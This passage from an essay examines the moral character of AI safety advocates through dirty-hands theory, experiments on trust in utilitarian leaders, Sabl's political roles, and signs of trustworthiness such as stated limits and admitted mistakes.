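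*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, conducted during the Covid-19 pandemic with 23,929 people in 22 countries. Participants read about leaders who took one side or the other on real dilemmas, such as whether scarce ventilators should go first to younger patients, or whether a country should send medicine abroad where it would do more good. In one measure, 17,591 people rated how far they trusted the leaders. In another, 12,638 people voted for a leader to handle a charitable donation, knowing that the leader could keep some of the money. On both measures, people placed less trust in leaders who accepted harm to some for the benefit of others, and more trust in leaders who counted everyone's welfare equally.

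AI safety advocates often hold both attitudes. They say they care about everyone alive, which on this evidence should make people trust them more, and some add that they would deceive or coerce people to save lives, which should make people trust them less. The studies don't test this directly, since they concern deaths and medical rationing, and the leaders in them were running a pandemic response, not a campaign. They also measure whom people trust, which may differ from who deserves trust.

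A later study, *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), varied the features of the dilemmas and asked participants for their own views. The features made some difference to whom participants trusted, but their own views mattered much more. Participants trusted people who shared their view on whether sacrificing people is acceptable. If this holds outside the laboratory, advocates who are comfortable with harmful means will trust each other and underestimate how untrustworthy they look to everyone else.

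Hesitation seems to count in a person's favour as well. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, found in two experiments that people judged someone more harshly for making an immoral choice quickly than for making it slowly, because speed suggested a lack of doubt. So people respond to reluctance much as Williams thought they should, though a person who knows this can pretend to hesitate.

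Edward Hall doubts that the public can judge such cases. If the theory of dirty hands is meant to instruct citizens, he thinks it teaches them the wrong lesson, because politicians often claim necessity falsely, and citizens who have learned to expect terrible acts from good leaders will be easier to fool. A defender could answer that the theory helps citizens decide afterwards which leaders chose a lesser evil and which simply did wrong. Hall replies that citizens would need information that hardly any existing democracy gives them. Private companies usually disclose even less. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, even the company's staff couldn't tell whether the directors had good reasons.

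Hall concludes that people who want responsible politics should largely avoid thinking in terms of dirty hands. His argument is strong against anyone who asks the public to excuse a wrong it can't examine. It is weaker against Williams, who asks citizens only to prefer people who dislike lying, not to decide whether a particular lie was necessary. And if citizens dropped the idea that a necessary wrong is still wrong, a leader who got away with one could call it right.

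### Different jobs, different virtues

Dramatic cases also give a misleading picture of most political work. In *Ruling Passions*, Sabl (2002) writes that in a fairly stable democracy most political hands are "sweaty with handshakes, not dirty with clear moral filth". He studies the American senator, moral activist and organiser, and calls all three roles offices, though only the senator's is official. Each serves democracy in its own way and needs its own qualities of character.

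A good senator slows down popular but badly designed proposals and looks for policies that voters will come to accept. Sabl contrasts Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader who helped pass the Civil Rights Act, with Joseph McCarthy, who inflamed the public's worst fears. A moral activist appeals to values the public already shares and tries to change opinion. Martin Luther King did this with great restraint, while Frances Willard, the nineteenth-century campaigner against alcohol, shows the harm activists can do when they try to remake society in the image of their religion. An organiser helps people with little power press for their own interests. Ella Baker of the civil rights movement wanted the people she organised to become more capable, whereas Sabl thinks Stokely Carmichael came to value confrontation for its own sake.

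An official who drafts AI rules needs the senator's patience, especially after a frightening incident, when the public may want a law quickly. Nate Soares resembles Sabl's moral activist, who should state the danger steadily, without watering it down to win a vote. But he also needs restraint, because activists easily come to believe that everyone should live by their own community's ideals. Someone who runs a local PauseAI group is closer to an organiser. She has to listen to members who care more about their jobs than about extinction, and keeping them angry to raise attendance at meetings would be a failure of character.

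This explains some of the bitterness among advocates. Officials' compromises look like cowardice to activists, and activists' refusal to compromise looks like vanity to officials. In *Barack Obama*, a short essay published by IPPR, Sabl calls for a "division of moral labor" in which people in each role respect the others' work. He also argues that the same person can rarely play more than one role well, and that anyone who changes roles has to change how they act. He thought Obama was right to give up the habits of an organiser and activist once in office. Yoshua Bengio may be an exception, since he chairs a cautious scientific report and also warns legislators bluntly in his own name, but he has to make clear each time which role he is in.

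Fishkin (2004), reviewing *Ruling Passions*, found it full of useful insights but thought that "the parts do not fit together". The book's scheme also has no place for an employee of an AI company, who bargains like a senator but represents no voters. And a division of labour doesn't excuse anyone from honesty. An official may reasonably say less than an activist, but listeners can object equally to a lie from either.

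Ngo is also concerned with character, but for a different reason. He thinks that when effective altruists and AI safety advocates were building organisations, they mainly needed firm moral rules, as the FTX fraud showed. Now that they influence whole governments, he thinks rules aren't enough, because politics has few clear lines and a person can do great damage without crossing one. When a start-up fails, its founder mostly just loses the start-up, but a bad law harms everyone under it. So he wants people who do the right things for the right reasons. As a warning, he cites the environmental movement, which he accuses of making climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. He admits that he put this provocatively, and the companies that sold the coal and oil surely deserve more of the blame.

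In the comments, Raemon, another LessWrong member, replied that being virtuous doesn't tell people what to do, and that it matters a great deal which virtues they have. He thought environmentalists had lacked particular virtues, not virtue ethics in general. This is a fair correction. Many opponents of nuclear power were sincere and public-spirited, but they probably most needed Weber's sense of proportion, which would have led them to compare the dangers of reactors with those of coal. Even then, they would have needed the figures to make the comparison.

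Ngo doesn't want guilt-ridden people with a sense of "heroic responsibility" in charge of sensitive work. The phrase, which Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised, means taking responsibility for the final outcome whatever anyone else does. One commenter agreed and wanted people to approach saving the world as they would a job. Another thought this was right for most people but said too few were willing to take heroic responsibility.

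Ngo's warning seems to contradict Walzer, who saw guilt as the sign of a moral politician. But Walzer's politician is guilty of a particular act, which he can admit and make amends for. An advocate who feels guilty for every risk she hasn't removed can never finish making amends, and she may accept any plan that promises relief. She would be safer to work with if she felt strong guilt about a specific lie she had told and accepted that other people are also responsible for the future.

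### Signs that other people can check

Employers, funders and allies can't see an advocate's motives, but they can see some of what she does. Stating her limits before anyone puts pressure on her is a good sign. "I would leave if the company became irresponsible" commits her to very little, because she can always decide that it hasn't. "I would leave if we hid a failed safety test from a regulator" gives her colleagues something to hold her to. Dario Amodei named two uses of Claude that he wouldn't allow the Pentagon, and he kept to them when the Pentagon threatened his company. But his company dropped its pledge to pause, so a stated limit is only weak evidence until someone keeps it at a sacrifice.

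Admitting a mistake is another good sign, particularly when nobody else has noticed it. If a campaigner misreports a survey on television and realises it later, she can say so in her next interview. A good admission states what was false and who relied on it. An admission that dwells on her own pain may be another form of the vanity Weber described.

Advocates also show that they are sincere when they make sacrifices, as Joseph Rotblat did by leaving the Manhattan Project. But sacrifice shows only sincerity, and a person who kills for a cause may be sincere too. A sacrifice counts in an advocate's favour when she bears the loss herself to avoid wronging someone else, as when an insider gives up a promotion rather than sign a misleading report.

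Large tests of this kind are rare and may come too late to be useful. Before giving someone a sensitive job, an employer can ask her former colleagues about smaller tests, such as whether she ever corrected a claim that was helping her side.
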